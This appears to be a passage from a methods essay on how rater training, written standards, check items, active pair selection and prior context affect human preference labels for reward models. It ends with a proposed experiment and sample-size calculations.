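Agreement between raters after training is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two experts in conference interpreting discussed sample performances and then scored five others separately. Their agreement was 0.97 for accuracy of meaning and 0.93 for language quality, where 1 is perfect. With only five performances, the confidence intervals had lower bounds of 0.74 and 0.27, and no untrained pair scored the same material for comparison. Two raters can also keep agreeing while their standards shift in the same direction.

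The evidence for written standards is a little better. Licht and colleagues gave raters a scale that defined each score with examples, such as a pair of sentences that disagree about who voted for whom. Agreement averaged 0.55, compared with 0.43 for a more loosely defined scale. But the new scale did worse in 5 of the 12 combinations of language and direction. It also covered only meaning and had one fewer category, so the examples may not explain the higher average. Raters still varied widely after instruction and training.

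For train bookings, a written standard could tie scores to facts, such as giving a 4 to any booking with the right train and price but missing refund terms. Setting that score in advance keeps raters from having to decide how serious the omission is, a judgment the previous booking might influence. The instructions could also tell raters to score the finished booking, because people who think they are teaching may reward improvement instead. It is untested whether such a standard keeps scores consistent when the mix of good and bad bookings changes.

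Items with known answers can show how accurate raters are. DeepMind's raters reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy on a set of reference recordings. But such items can also change how raters score the items around them. In the translation competition, organizers damaged some sentences in a document to check that raters were paying attention. Knowles and Lo compared the scores raters gave the untouched sentences in this document with the scores the same sentences got in the undamaged version. On average, sentences after a damaged one scored 1.9 points lower on a 100-point scale, while those before any damage scored 0.26 points higher.

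The drop is small, with a median difference of zero between the two scores, and it disappeared in the English–Japanese data and in one earlier year's competition. Raters may have lost trust in the whole translation because its sentences belong together, and that loss of trust is less likely with unrelated bookings. Even so, a developer should avoid putting an absurd check item in the middle of a long task. Telling raters the answers also causes a problem, since people who get corrections tend to miss more failures once failures are rare.

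### Selecting informative pairs

Active selection means choosing the comparisons the reward model should learn most from. The obvious choice is a pair whose outcome the model can't predict, but a pair can be unpredictable for two reasons.

Suppose a developer has two candidate reward models and trusts them equally. For one pair of answers, the first model gives answer A a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. For another pair, both models give each answer a 50% chance. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a rater's choice on the first pair provides about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right, while a choice on the second provides none. Picking pairs on which the models' predictions differ avoids using labels on answers that really are equally good.

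Most of the evidence comes from simulations, such as the one in which Asghari and colleagues needed a tenth as many choices. Metz and colleagues cite an experiment by Bıyık and colleagues in which choosing questions by expected information worked well with 27 human participants. That experiment doesn't show whether people's standards change over weeks of answering selected questions.

Active selection also changes the mix of quality that raters see, often toward pairs of similar quality. Raters may start to treat small differences as large ones, or get tired and choose carelessly. The selected pairs also can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. A cautious version would select half of the pairs actively, draw the other half at random, and shuffle them into one queue. The random half would be used to measure progress and check whether raters' choices were becoming less consistent.

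### The missing experiment

No study described so far has used preference labels for a language model to separate the effect of which answers people judge from the effect of what they saw beforehand. An experiment could do so by varying the two independently.

The answers to be judged, called the targets, would come either from the model being trained or from other models, and a separate panel would match the two groups for quality. Before judging any targets, each rater would score a set of 80 other answers that was mostly poor, evenly mixed or mostly good. All three sets would have the same best and worst answers and similar topics and lengths. Half of each set would come from each source. Each rater's set and the targets that followed it would be chosen at random.

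Within each source, the targets would be the same whatever the raters had seen before. Song and colleagues similarly had the same three translators judge each translation in all three formats. Here, one group of raters should give the ratings and another should make the comparisons, because someone who has just rated two answers may repeat that verdict when choosing between them.

If evaluators who saw mostly poor answers rate the identical targets differently from those who saw mostly good ones, context has changed their judgments. With enough labels, the developer could also train a reward model on each group's data. If the two groups rated the same answers after seeing different mixes, any difference between their models beyond chance would come from the judgments. To measure the effect of the examples instead, the developer could compare models trained on ratings of answers from different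 sources, given by evaluators who had all seen the same mix. To test whether the shift lasts, the developer could give everyone an evenly mixed session a week later and then have them rate the targets again.

The number of raters depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a difference δ between two groups whose ratings have standard deviation s, the usual formula for the number of independent ratings in each group is

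n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²s²/δ².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a shift of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, n is about 175. With that n, the experiment could detect a shift slightly smaller than the smallest laboratory context effect on Parducci's list, converted to a five-point scale.

Those 175 ratings must be independent, which in practice means one from each of 175 people. Ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten ratings from ten people, because a lenient person is lenient every time. If each person gives k ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

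1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With ten ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 648 ratings, or 65 people. Each additional rating per person helps less, and even with unlimited ratings per person, each group would need at least 53 people.

Having raters score a few targets before they see the 80 context answers would help more, because the analysis could then adjust for how lenient each rater already was. If raters' average scores before and after seeing the context answers have a correlation of 0.7, the experiment needs about half as many raters.

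Other questions need larger samples. Detecting whether the quality mix shifts ratings of one source by 0.3 points more than ratings of the other would take about 350 independent ratings in each of the four groups compared. For comparisons, detecting a change from 50% to 60% in how often people prefer one answer would take about 385 independent choices per group. With only 175 choices per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 15 percentage points, so finding no effect would not show that comparisons are unaffected by context.
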